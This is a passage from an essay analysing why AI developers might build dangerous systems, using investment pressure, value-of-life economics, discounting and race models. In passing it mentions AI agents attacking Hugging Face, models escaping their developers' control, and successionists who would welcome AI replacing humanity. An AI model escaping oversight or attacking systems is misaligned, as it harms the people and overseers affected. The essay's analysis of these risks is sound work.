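OpenAI also depends on new investment. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 and was on course to spend it by 2028, CNA reports. In September it wanted another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and was still struggling to find enough investors, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). If OpenAI announced a long pause, investors who had paid for rapid growth might refuse to fund more computing, which would force the company to cut spending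 or renegotiate its contracts.

Anthropic's founders have more freedom, because a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes. On the day of the IPO, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, whatever the business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Public shareholders can't outvote him and his co-founders if they keep that promise. A long pause would still be difficult, because Anthropic would have to keep paying its suppliers.

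### Motives other than money

In 2015, The New Yorker reported a conversation in which Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton why he worked on AI when he expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". His answer is unusually frank evidence that curiosity can outweigh a danger that a scientist takes seriously. It is weaker evidence about danger to the scientist himself, because Hinton then expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, when he would be over 120.

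Amodei talks more about medicine. At the IPO he recalled losing his father to a disease that later became curable, and said that AI could speed up medical research. Anthropic's filing describes both a coming "age of miracles" and "existential risks to society" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Medical progress is partly a private gain for developers, since they and their families get ill too. Someone who expects AI to cure a common cancer may also see slowing down as dangerous, because more people would die of it with each year of delay.

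Status is a harder motive to document because people seldom admit to wanting it. AI research offers it, as Hinton's Nobel Prize shows. Status also depends on rank, so a company that releases a slightly weaker but safer model may lose the prestige of having the best one, even if the model sells well.

The wish to steer the technology is different because danger can strengthen it. People who think AI is dangerous have more reason to care who builds it, and those who think it could kill everyone may feel they have to be among the builders, as Neel Nanda does. Moran reports that Amodei called the arrival of machine intelligence "a rare opportunity to shape it for the better". He and his co-founders had left OpenAI after disagreements over the direction of AI development, and then started another AI company.

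Even if others would build the system anyway, building it to steer how it develops makes sense only if the person can make it safer. A founder with $20 billion in the company has a strong financial incentive to believe that the company makes the world safer, and it is hard to check whether she is right. She may still be sincere, and wanting to steer the technology can also lead to caution. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that employees might leave if they felt it was not living up to its safety values. Many of them joined because of those values, so the company could lose people it needs if it neglects safety.

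### Would safer products bring the same gains?

The danger of a risky system should be weighed only against what its developer would gain by building it instead of a safer one. If the risky system would earn $10 billion and the safer one $8 billion, the developer gains $2 billion by taking the risk.

Much current revenue doesn't obviously depend on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying ones, according to Exame. Many of them presumably want help with ordinary writing and questions. Advertising in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, brings in an annualised $3 billion. Refusing harmful customers also looks affordable. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules, Nolan reports. That is around $2 billion on nine months' revenue.

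The danger is harder to remove from the AI systems that businesses buy. Businesses now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, according to *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* (Ryan, 2026), and coding agents are an important part of that market. The autonomy that makes these agents worth paying for also makes them harder to control. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is also preparing models for cybersecurity. The skills that let OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face would also help a company test its own defences.

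In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that the company will lose to rivals without it. Mowshowitz is a blogger who worries about extinction from AI, and he is summarizing a long legal document. But Anthropic has already handed much of the work to its own models. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), it said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September.

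Customers buy the better model that self-improvement produces, not the self-improvement itself. If every developer improved its models more slowly, customers would get similar models later. Much of the value of self-improvement to Anthropic therefore comes from having better models before its rivals do.

Sales figures suggest that a developer would lose a lot of revenue by falling behind. OpenAI's revenue surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled. Unnamed people blamed the stall largely on the disappointing debut of its next model, GPT-6.2. Two months of sales are weak evidence, but business customers can often switch to a rival's model if it is better. A developer could therefore lose customers by holding back alone, though the industry would keep most of them if every developer held back.

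Developers can profit from some kinds of safety research because customers will pay for an agent that makes fewer mistakes and doesn't delete their files. Developers have less to gain commercially from checking whether a model that already behaves well for customers would still behave well if it could escape its developers' control.

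## How much risk to their own lives would self-interested developers accept?

People often accept a small chance of death in return for something they want, as when they drive to work or take a dangerous job for better pay. Someone building a risky AI system might reason the same way. Her decision is simplest if she has no rivals and a dangerous system would kill her at once. She then has to decide how large a chance of death to accept, and in return for what.

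### A career against humanity's future

The example from AI Impacts of a person who risks humanity's future to save a career contains a simple rule for when to stop. Let *p* be the chance that the model is the dangerous one, *V* the value that the person places on humanity's future (including their own life), and *C* what they would lose by calling off the project. They should stop if

*p* × *V* > *C*, or in other words if *V* > *C* ÷ *p*.

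If the risk is 1% and stopping would mean giving up a whole career, a developer should stop only if they value humanity's future at more than 100 careers. If stopping would mean giving up a tenth of a career, the threshold is ten careers. At a 10% risk, these thresholds fall to ten careers and one, so how much the developer would give up matters as much as the danger.

A purely selfish person would count only her own life in *V*. Death would end her career along with everything else she enjoys, so her life must be worth more than one career to her. If the risk is 10% and stopping would mean giving up a tenth of her career, she should stop. But if the risk is 1% and stopping would mean giving up her whole career, she should stop only if her life is worth more than 100 careers to her, and few people would say that it is.

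Most people care about others, but perhaps not enough to change the result. AI Impacts points out that few people give away much of their money, even though it would do more for someone poorer. This is only indirect evidence about developers, because many people who give little to charity would still refuse to endanger strangers.

### The price of a 1% risk

American government agencies put a dollar value on lives when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Agencies routinely use about $10 million or more for an average American, according to the economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

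If a person values their life at $10 million, a 1% risk of death is equivalent to losing $100,000, more than annual US GDP per person. But an AI developer's employee may have much more than that to gain. An Anthropic engineer with options on 100,000 shares had a paper gain of about $8 million at the IPO price. If continuing a risky project would increase her wealth by even 2% of that, or $160,000, it would be worth a 1% risk of death to her.

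The same rate helps explain why a client would hire a $100 AI lawyer instead of a $10,000 human one. She saves $9,900, which is roughly the price of a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Using the AI for one legal case clearly adds less than that to her own risk, so it is the better choice for her.

The $100,000 is only the private cost of a 1% risk. If the risk is to all 8 billion people, the social cost at $100,000 each is $800 trillion, more than 500 times what Anthropic was worth at its IPO. People in poorer countries couldn't pay that much to avoid the risk, but the cost to the roughly 340 million Americans alone is still $34 trillion. A developer with 5,000 employees that cared only about its own staff would pay at most $500 million to remove the risk, about 3% of Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026.

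Even so, selfish people have a reason to pay for safety. Jones calculates that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk would be worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even if people cared nothing for future generations. In his central case, where AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, the best amount is 15.8% of GDP a year. He had to guess how much safety the money would buy. He also assumes that everyone shares the expense, whereas a developer acting alone would pay for everyone else's protection.

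### Why large risks are different

Hardly anyone would accept an 80% chance of death for the engineer's $8 million, even though simple multiplication implies that the money would make up for the risk. The value of a statistical life describes how people treat small risks. It can't be scaled up to large ones, partly because the engineer can spend the money only if she survives. Even if every dollar mattered equally to her, she would need $40 million to accept an 80% risk. She would actually need more, because each extra dollar matters less as she gets richer.

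Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a model that allows for both effects. Economists use the word utility for how good an outcome is for someone. If death has a utility of zero, a person should accept a risk *p* when

(1 − *p*) × utility after success > utility now.

Jones estimates utility now from the $10 million value of life. A 40-year-old American might have 40 more years to live, so each year is worth about $250,000. That is about six times what an average American consumes in a year, so utility now is 6.

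How much risk is worth taking depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, about 0.7. Utility therefore has no upper limit, so a large enough fortune could justify any risk short of certain death.

Relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. It is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Each doubling of consumption then adds half as much utility as the one before, starting at 0.5. Even infinite consumption would raise utility only from 6 to 7. If death has a utility of 0, the person should therefore never accept more than a 1 in 7 chance of death, or about 14%.

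For each level of risk, the table uses Jones's figures to show how much an average American would need to consume for the rest of her life to accept that risk, as a multiple of what she consumes now.

| Chance of death | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 times | 1.06 times | 1.07 times |
| 5% | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 1.9 times | 3 times | No amount is enough |
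| 14% | 2.7 times | 43 times | No amount is enough |
| 20% | 4.5 times | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 50% | About 400 times | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The first row matches the earlier calculation, because an extra 6% of $40,000 a year for 40 years is about $100,000. The columns differ widely only for large risks.

Jones finds it unappealing that, under logarithmic utility, people would accept almost certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, and notes that many economists assume a coefficient of relative risk aversion above 1. But these figures are for ordinary people, and those who start AI companies may well be less risk-averse, since starting a company is itself risky.

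The 14% limit also assumes that people would get no richer without AI. In a fuller version of the model, consumption grows by 2% a year even without AI, so AI adds less. With a risk aversion of 2, the largest acceptable risk is 7.1% if AI makes consumption infinite and 4.9% if it raises growth to 10% a year. With a risk aversion of 3, the limits are 2.6% and 1.9%.

Jones also considers a technology that raises consumption by 10% for each year people use it, but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. With logarithmic utility, people should use it for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they shouldn't use it at all in either case. Jones says he made up these rates, so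 the example mainly shows that a small disagreement about the danger can reverse the decision.

Rich people should accept less risk of death for money than poor people, because extra money benefits them less. With a risk aversion of 2 and no growth without AI, someone who consumes ten times the American average should accept at most a 1.4% risk of death, however much money is on offer. For someone who consumes 100 times the average, or about $4 million a year, the limit is 0.14%. An Anthropic founder with nearly $20 billion in shares can easily afford to consume that much, so if the model is right about her, she shouldn't accept even a 1% risk of death for money alone.

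Yet several heads of AI companies have publicly put the risk from AI far above 1%. They may think their own next AI system adds very little to that risk, or they may be much less risk-averse than the economic model assumes. They may also want something other than money.

### If success brought a longer life

Powerful AI might cure diseases as well as make people richer. Jones supposes that it halves the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If AI also raises growth to 10% a year, the largest acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% with a risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with a risk aversion of 3.

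Extra years matter so much because they don't lose value the way extra money does. Jones gives later years slightly less weight, so a life expectancy of 100 years counts as 50 and one of 200 years counts as about 67. Someone with no use for more money should still accept up to a 25% risk of death to go from 100 years to 200, because a 75% chance of 67 years is worth 50. The founder who would refuse a 1% risk for another billion dollars might accept a much larger one for better medicine. This fits with Amodei's emphasis on curing disease, but it isn't evidence that he has made such a calculation.

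Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a much larger gain. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities, and he asks when launching it would be best for people who are alive now, leaving future generations out. He assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average. If a superintelligence could keep everyone as safe from death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, their yearly chance of dying would be about 0.07% and they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, rather than never, gives them more expected years of life if

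(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

Hunt and Yampolskiy, among others, have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who will die of the disease without it. Everyone alive today will likewise die eventually if medicine doesn't improve.

The 97% figure depends heavily on how much longer people would live. Bostrom also considers a superintelligence that adds only 20 years, and the limit falls to 33%. The 97% figure depends even more on counting every year of a very long life equally. Suppose someone thinks a successful launch has only a 1% chance of giving her 1,400 years, and that she would otherwise get her usual 40. By this method, she should still accept up to a 25% chance of immediate death, which hardly anyone would do.

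Bostrom recognises the problem, and observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. His later models therefore include modest risk aversion. His middle setting would by itself lower the 97% limit only to about 93%, and under it people would still accept a 40% chance of death to double their remaining years. Giving less weight to distant years lowers the limit more, to about 44% at a discount rate of 3% a year.

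### The value of waiting

A developer can also delay a launch to make the system safer. In Bostrom's basic model, if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and more than nine years when it starts at 50%.

The delay is short in the 20% case because people die while they wait. The first year of safety work lowers the risk by two percentage points, but an average person in the model has a 2.5% chance of dying in that year. A healthy 25-year-old engineer in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance, so she gains far more from waiting. Bostrom agrees that young, healthy people can wait longer, and that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch. Many AI engineers are young, healthy and well paid, so they should be unusually patient if they are thinking only of themselves.

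Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should reach the necessary capabilities quickly, then pause for perhaps a few months or years before full deployment. They can learn more about safety during the pause because they have the real system to study. His argument gives a selfish developer a reason to build a dangerous system but also to delay releasing it.

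### Would anyone really accept such risks?

Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to what it leaves out. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter compared the paper's viewpoint to that of someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing other people, and added that by this reasoning, every past generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

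Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the viewpoint all things considered, and sees it as one part of a more complicated view. The objections are good reasons not to base public policy on the model, but they matter less for predicting what a selfish developer would do, because that developer really would ignore future generations. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) similarly concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should take bigger gambles with AI than humanity as a whole should, because they can lose only their own remaining decades, while humanity might lose many thousands of years.

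In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that real people reason the way Bostrom's model assumes. He imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects that most would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would find the question bizarre. His guess is plausible, since people who doubt the reward is real won't risk their lives for it. But some AI developers believe in it much more firmly than the average person does.

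Few people have publicly named a limit, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his at a 2% chance of extinction from AI, according to Häggström (2025), *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. Aaronson calls the largest such chance a person would accept their "Faust parameter". He thinks a 2% risk is worth taking because AI might save humanity from other dangers. His limit covers AI development as a whole, so it would leave very little room for risk from any one model. Some people inside AI companies estimate the danger at 10% or more, which is far above his limit.

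### Builders who would accept being replaced

All these calculations treat human extinction as a loss, but some people, whom Häggström calls AI successionists, would welcome AI systems replacing humanity. It is unclear how many of these people work for leading developers.

A successionist who wants to go on living still has a selfish reason to avoid a system that might kill her. That reason is weaker if she cares about the AI systems' future as parents care about their children's. Suppose her life now has a utility of 6, unlimited wealth would raise it to 7, and she gives a future in which AI systems have replaced everyone a utility of 3. She should then accept a risk of extinction of up to 1 in 4, instead of the 1 in 7 she should accept if she gave that future a utility of 0. If she values that future at 6 or more, no risk of extinction is too high for her.

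A developer who accepts being replaced by AI might still care which system replaces her. A system that killed everyone and then spent eternity on some pointless task might seem no better to her than an empty planet. That would give her a reason to avoid some kinds of misaligned AI, though not to protect human life in general.

A less extreme attitude is probably more common. AI Impacts notes that many people say they don't intrinsically care whether humanity exists in the long run. These people don't want AI to replace humanity, and most of them presumably don't want to die. Extinction threatens them and the people they love, which can be enough to deter them if the risk is large or the gain is small.

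### Gambling with other people's lives

Häggström objects to these gambles mainly because developers take them on behalf of everyone else. He asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes, but any sane passenger would refuse because the jump has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

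The driver should refuse too, because he would be accepting a 1% chance of death to save five minutes. If his life is valued at $10 million, that risk is equivalent to losing $100,000. A developer who stands to gain millions has a much stronger reason to take the same risk. The driver also asks his passengers, whereas Häggström says that Sam Altman has asked very few, or perhaps none, of the 8 billion people whose lives a new OpenAI model might endanger.

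He wants democratic consent rather than a veto for each of those people, which would prohibit almost any large project. In his reply to Bostrom, he suggests that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He also accepts that some risks are too small to worry about, and wouldn't object to the release of a model with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. Much of his disagreement with the companies is therefore about the size of the risk, which he puts at well over 10% for AI at present. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

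The world's population might accept the risk too. Jones's reasoning implies that people with less money should accept larger risks to become richer, and Bostrom's implies that people who are old or ill should as well. An average American with a risk aversion of 2 might accept a 5% risk in exchange for a 50% higher lifetime income. But this assumes she would receive that income, and a founder's shares can make the founder rich even if nobody else's income rises. A purely self-interested founder has no reason to consider what risk other people would accept, or whether they will get anything in return.

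## Do decision-makers discount distant harm too heavily to be deterred?

A dangerous AI system might take years to harm its builders but could make them money almost immediately. A founder who sold shares in 2027 and died in an AI disaster in 2060 would have 33 years to spend the proceeds. Grace concedes that such a delay could make a risky system worth building for decision-makers. AI Impacts assumed in 2022 that in many scenarios the disaster would come decades after the decisions that led to it.

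### Time, probability and other people

People use the word "discounting" for at least three ways of giving a harm less weight. Suppose an engineer thinks her project has a 10% chance of causing an accident in 20 years, which would cost her and a stranger $1 million each. She may give the accident less weight because it is far off, which is time discounting, or impatience. She should also multiply the loss by 10% because the accident may not happen, which is an expected value calculation she should make even if she were perfectly patient. She may also care less about the stranger's loss than about her own.

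If she ignores the stranger and discounts at 5% a year, she values her own $1 million loss at $100,000 after adjusting for its 10% probability, and at about $38,000 after also adjusting for the 20-year delay. If she learned that the accident would come in two years instead, she would value her loss at about $91,000, but she would still ignore the stranger.

People can give little weight to a distant disaster without being impatient. A disaster in 2060 leaves more than 30 years for someone to find a way to prevent it, so an engineer may reasonably think it less likely than one in 2029. She may also die of something else first. If she is 60 now, a disaster in 50 years will almost certainly not harm her, so if she is purely selfish she can ignore it however patient she is. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) adds that people may dismiss the risk of extinction because it has never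 happened before. Those people think extinction is improbable, and telling them that the danger is close won't necessarily change that.

### What delay does to a loss

A future harm's weight today is its size divided by (1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *r* is the yearly discount rate and *t* is the number of years until the harm. At 5%, a harm three years away counts for about 86% of its full size.

| Years until the harm | Weight at 5% a year | At 12% | At 33% |
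|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 71% | 43% |
| 10 | 61% | 32% | 6% |
| 16 | 46% | 16% | 1% |
| 24 | 31% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 9% | 0.3% | Almost nothing |

Models of whole economies typically use a discount rate of around 5%, according to the economists Growiec and Prettner. A rate of 12% is close to the return large American companies required on their investments in 1990. Growiec and Prettner also cite a review of many studies that found an average rate of 33% among adults in experiments, but they warn that estimates for individuals are extremely uncertain and depend on the setting.

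Discounting a future harm can be rational when the harm is financial. A company that will owe $1 billion in 20 years and can earn 7% a year on its savings can cover the whole debt by setting aside $258 million now. Savings can't replace a life, so this reason doesn't apply to the developer's own death. Yet people seem to discount their health too, and in the studies that Growiec and Prettner cite, they tended to be less patient about health than about money.

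### The extra penalty on anything that isn't immediate

If people applied the 33% rate over a lifetime, a pension of $1,000 in 30 years would be worth 19 cents to them today, and hardly anyone would save for retirement. A likely explanation for the high rate is present bias, an extra discount people apply to anything that isn't immediate. A simple model multiplies all future gains and losses by the same fraction, say 0.7, on top of the yearly discount rate.

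Someone with that fraction and a 5% discount rate would want $150 in a year to give up $100 today, which an experimenter would record as a 50% discount rate. Over a 30-year wait, the same person's choices would imply a rate of only about 6%, because the penalty for not being immediate applies once, however long the wait. Present bias therefore has little effect on how someone weighs a harm in 2040 against one in 2060, but it can make even next year's harm seem much smaller than today's gain.

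Present bias can also make people abandon their own plans. Suppose the head of an AI company is considering an extra month of safety tests before a launch next year. The delay would cost her $8 million at launch and save her $10 million one year later. She discounts the savings by 5% because they come a year after the cost, which leaves $9.5 million. She also cuts both amounts by 30% because both are in the future, but the savings are still larger, so she plans to run the tests. On launch day, the $8 million cost is immediate and counts in full, while the savings are still in the future and count as only $6.7 million. She cancels the tests, although she has learned nothing new about the model. If she knew she would do this, she could sign a contract beforehand that let an outside tester block the launch.

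### The returns that companies demand

A company usually approves an investment only if it expects the return to exceed a minimum, called a hurdle rate, which works as the company's discount rate. *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (Poterba and Summers, 1995) reports a 1990 survey that asked the chief executives of the Fortune 1,000, a list of large American firms, what hurdle rates they used. The average across 228 usable replies was 12.2% a year after inflation, although shares had historically returned about 7% and corporate bonds less than 2%. These companies were apparently willing to turn down projects that would have returned more than the stock market.

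Executives who worried about short-sightedness may have been more likely to answer the survey, as Poterba and Summers acknowledge. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, avoided this problem by using what managers told investors on conference calls between 2002 and 2021. Their team read 74,000 paragraphs and found discount rates for 1,284 firms. The average was 15.7%, while firms estimated their cost of capital at 8.4%. Much of the gap arose because many firms left head-office costs out of their forecasts and raised their discount rates to compensate. When the forecasts clearly included all these costs, the average was 11.5%. This figure includes inflation, unlike the 12.2% in the earlier survey.

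The rest of the gap may also have causes other than impatience. Poterba and Summers suggest that some managers raise the hurdle rate because their staff submit over-optimistic forecasts. In *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan argue that firms demand a higher return when the option to invest later is valuable. Suppose a project costs $100 million and is equally likely to bring in $150 million or $70 million, for an expected profit of $10 million. If waiting a year would reveal which it is, the firm could invest only in the good case. Its expected profit would then be $25 million, or about $23 million today at a 10% discount rate, so a firm that refuses the project this year is being patient. The same reasoning would favour delaying an AI system that might be dangerous if a year of research would show whether it is safe.

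A high discount rate shrinks distant profits as well as distant harm, so a company that discounts at 12% should care as little about a dollar of profit in 2050 as about a dollar of loss that year. Investors who fund OpenAI's losses in the hope of later profits are looking beyond the next year, though some may plan to sell their shares long before the profits arrive. If the profits and the disaster would both come in 2035, discounting reduces them in the same proportion and gives no reason to build, except to people whose own gains come before the disaster.

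Companies could still discount harms more than profits, because most use more than one hurdle rate. In the 1990 survey, the average gap between a company's highest and lowest rates was 11.2 percentage points. The few executives who explained the gap suggested that strategic projects, such as entering a new market or defending market share, got the low rates. Frontier AI looks like a strategic project, while safety work might look like an ordinary expense. A company that used 5% for AI profits and 16% for safety work would value $100 million of profit in ten years at $61 million, but preventing a $100 million accident in the same year at $23 million. There is no direct evidence that AI companies do this.

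### Pressure to meet this quarter's target

Even a manager who is not impatient herself can neglect the long term if she thinks investors will punish her for a bad quarter. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, and found that 78% would give up some economic value for smoother earnings. To meet an earnings target, 80% would cut spending in areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value.

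They also asked executives about a project that would return 16% a year at a company whose capital cost 12%. It was worth doing, but it would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. If the company would still meet analysts' forecasts, executives put the chance of the project going ahead at 80% on average. If the company would miss them because of the project, the average fell to 59%. Technology companies were more sensitive to earnings targets than others. Among their executives, 90% said they would cut discretionary spending to meet a target, and 72% said they would delay a project.

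The executives mostly thought they were choosing the lesser evil, because investors may treat narrowly missing a target as a sign of hidden problems. Many also feared for their careers, and one told the researchers, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." But the choices were hypothetical, roughly 10% of executives responded, and the sacrifices they had in mind were small or moderate. The researchers didn't ask whether they would risk a catastrophe. Still, a company can cut safety testing this quarter, like maintenance, without customers noticing, so it may be among the first things cut.

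Anthropic's executives now face some of this pressure because the company has public shareholders. Its founders have less to fear than most managers because those shareholders can't outvote them.

Anthropic's employees have a more specific reason to care about the near future. If an engineer with options on 100,000 shares sells 35% of them after the company reports its 2026 results, a $5 fall in the share price just before the sale would cost her $175,000. The same fall in 2030 would cost her nothing on those shares. She would therefore prefer any delay to a worrying model to come after she has sold, though she may have no say in the decision.

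It is less clear that companies in general are short-sighted. In a survey for the consultancy McKinsey and a Canadian pension fund, Bailey, Bérubé and colleagues (2014) found that 79% of business leaders felt the most pressure to deliver financial results within two years or less. However, people can feel pressure without giving in to it. Credit Suisse (2014) argued that short-termism is very difficult to prove, that many of its supposed symptoms don't withstand scrutiny, and that companies sometimes have good reasons to plan over shorter periods.

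Most of the chief executives Poterba and Summers surveyed in 1990 denied being short-sighted. Some 81% said they had never turned down a profitable investment because the stock market might penalise it, and only 24% thought their company's horizon had shortened over the previous ten years. Companies spent an average of 21% of their research budgets on projects that would take more than five years to pay off, up from an estimated 19% a decade earlier. But the executives also said they would increase long-term investment by an average of 21% if the stock market valued it properly, which is hard to reconcile with never having turned any down. They also tended to believe they took a longer view than their American competitors. People probably flatter themselves on this subject, so these denials deserve less trust than the admissions that Graham and colleagues collected.

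### Can fear of extinction make people less careful?

Growiec and Prettner argue that a greater danger of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it. If you might die before you can enjoy something, you have a reason to enjoy it sooner. In their model, each person has a yearly chance *m* of dying individually, and humanity has a yearly chance *M* of going extinct. A selfish person then gives each year (1 − *m*) × (1 − *M*) times as much weight as the year before.

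If a decision-maker has a 1% yearly risk of dying and believes there is no risk of human extinction, a benefit she will receive in 20 years has 82% of the weight of one she receives now. If she comes to believe that there is also a 2% yearly risk of extinction, this falls to 55%. In this model, she discounts future benefits only because she might not be alive to receive them.

The risk of extinction has a larger effect on how much people discount the future if they care about their descendants as much as themselves. If the population is constant, such a parent can expect someone in her family to enjoy whatever she leaves behind, so her own mortality doesn't make her impatient. But extinction would kill her descendants too. Learning of a 2% yearly risk of extinction lowers the weight she gives the 20th year from 100% to 67%.

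Prevention costs money now and saves lives later, so people who care less about later years should be less willing to pay for it. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI, will work. Those people can support the measure while lowering their estimate of the danger.

That exception is broad. The table uses the formula to show how many years of life a selfish person with a 1% individual risk of death each year could expect to gain if the risk of extinction were permanently lowered.

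| Yearly risk of extinction | Years she can expect to live | Years gained by lowering the risk by one percentage point | By halving it | By removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 50 | 17 | 50 |
| 2% | 34 | 17 | 17 | 66 |
| 4% | 20 | 5 | 13 | 80 |

Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth much less to a developer when the total risk is high, because she will probably die soon anyway. Growiec and Prettner describe this paradox. But removing the whole risk is worth more when the risk is high, so a developer who is the only source of the danger, and can remove it by not building, has a stronger reason to stop when the danger is greater. The paradox is more relevant to someone whose safety research could remove only a small part of a large risk.

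The effect on patience is also modest at the levels of risk that many people inside AI companies mention. At a discount rate of 5%, a benefit in ten years counts for 61% of its full value. For someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction before then, it counts for 55%. The model is theoretical, and Growiec and Prettner don't test whether people who become more worried about extinction actually save less or spend less on safety.

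### How far away is the harm?

AI Impacts' assumption of a decades-long delay is harder to rely on now. Forecasts published in 2026 range from Paul Christiano's "very near term" to mid-century and beyond. The later dates come from the survey of AI researchers and are for AI capabilities, so any disaster could come later still or never.

An engineer who values her life at $10 million should accept up to a 1.6% risk of immediate death for a gain of $160,000. If she discounts at 5% a year, that limit rises to 1.9% for a death three years away, 2.6% for one ten years away, and about 5% for one 24 years away. Even at 12%, a three-year delay raises the limit only to 2.2%. Delay makes her more willing to build the system, but over a few years it matters far less than whether she thinks the risk is 1% or 10%.

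Delay explains even less about the founders. In Jones's model with a risk aversion of 2, someone as rich as them should accept at most a 0.14% immediate risk of death for more money. Suppose one founder thinks her own project has a 10% chance of killing her. For the delay alone to make that risk acceptable, the disaster would have to be about 87 years away at a discount rate of 5%, or 38 years away at 12%. If she expects it within a decade and still builds, she probably wants something other than money, doubts her own project adds much to the danger, or differs greatly from the person in the model.

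Someone who expected a disaster in 2029 would also expect little time to spend what she earned. If she were certain of it, she would have no use for a fortune she couldn't access until 2030. People who put the risk at 10% still have, by their own estimate, a 90% chance of needing their savings, so they keep most of their reason to earn money.

Time discounting remains a good explanation for harms that build up slowly, even if very capable AI arrives soon. The clients who each save $9,900 by hiring an AI lawyer eventually lose $50,000 each. If that loss comes 30 years later, it is equivalent to losing about $11,600 today at a discount rate of 5%, so the clients would be better off agreeing not to hire AI lawyers. At any rate above about 5.5%, the loss is worth less today than the $9,900 saved, and the clients would all prefer AI lawyers even if they decided together, understood the danger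 and bore the full loss themselves.

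## Why would rivals race towards a catastrophe they would all suffer?

Refusing to build a dangerous AI system protects a developer only if nobody else builds one. A shared catastrophe is a disaster that harms everyone, including all developers, whichever developer caused it. In several economic models, rivals race towards such a catastrophe even though they understand the danger and all seem to have the same reason to stop.

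Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this kind, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8, another has 0.6, and both think losing is as bad as a disaster. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 0.3, and the weaker team could win by cutting its own safety below 0.3. To be sure of winning, the stronger team has to cut its safety to just under 0.2, so that the weaker team can't beat it even with no safety. The stronger team then wins the race, but the chance of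 disaster is about 80%.

### Why the size of the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses the end of a race, when two rivals can each deploy a powerful AI system or wait. He has the United States and China in mind, but the reasoning also applies to companies. Whoever deploys first is the leader and pays an investment *I*. The system is safe with probability *s*, and the leader then wins a prize *V*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each rival *D*. If the follower gets nothing from a safe system, their expected payoffs are:

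Leader: *s* × *V* − (1 − *s*) × *D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *s*) × *D*

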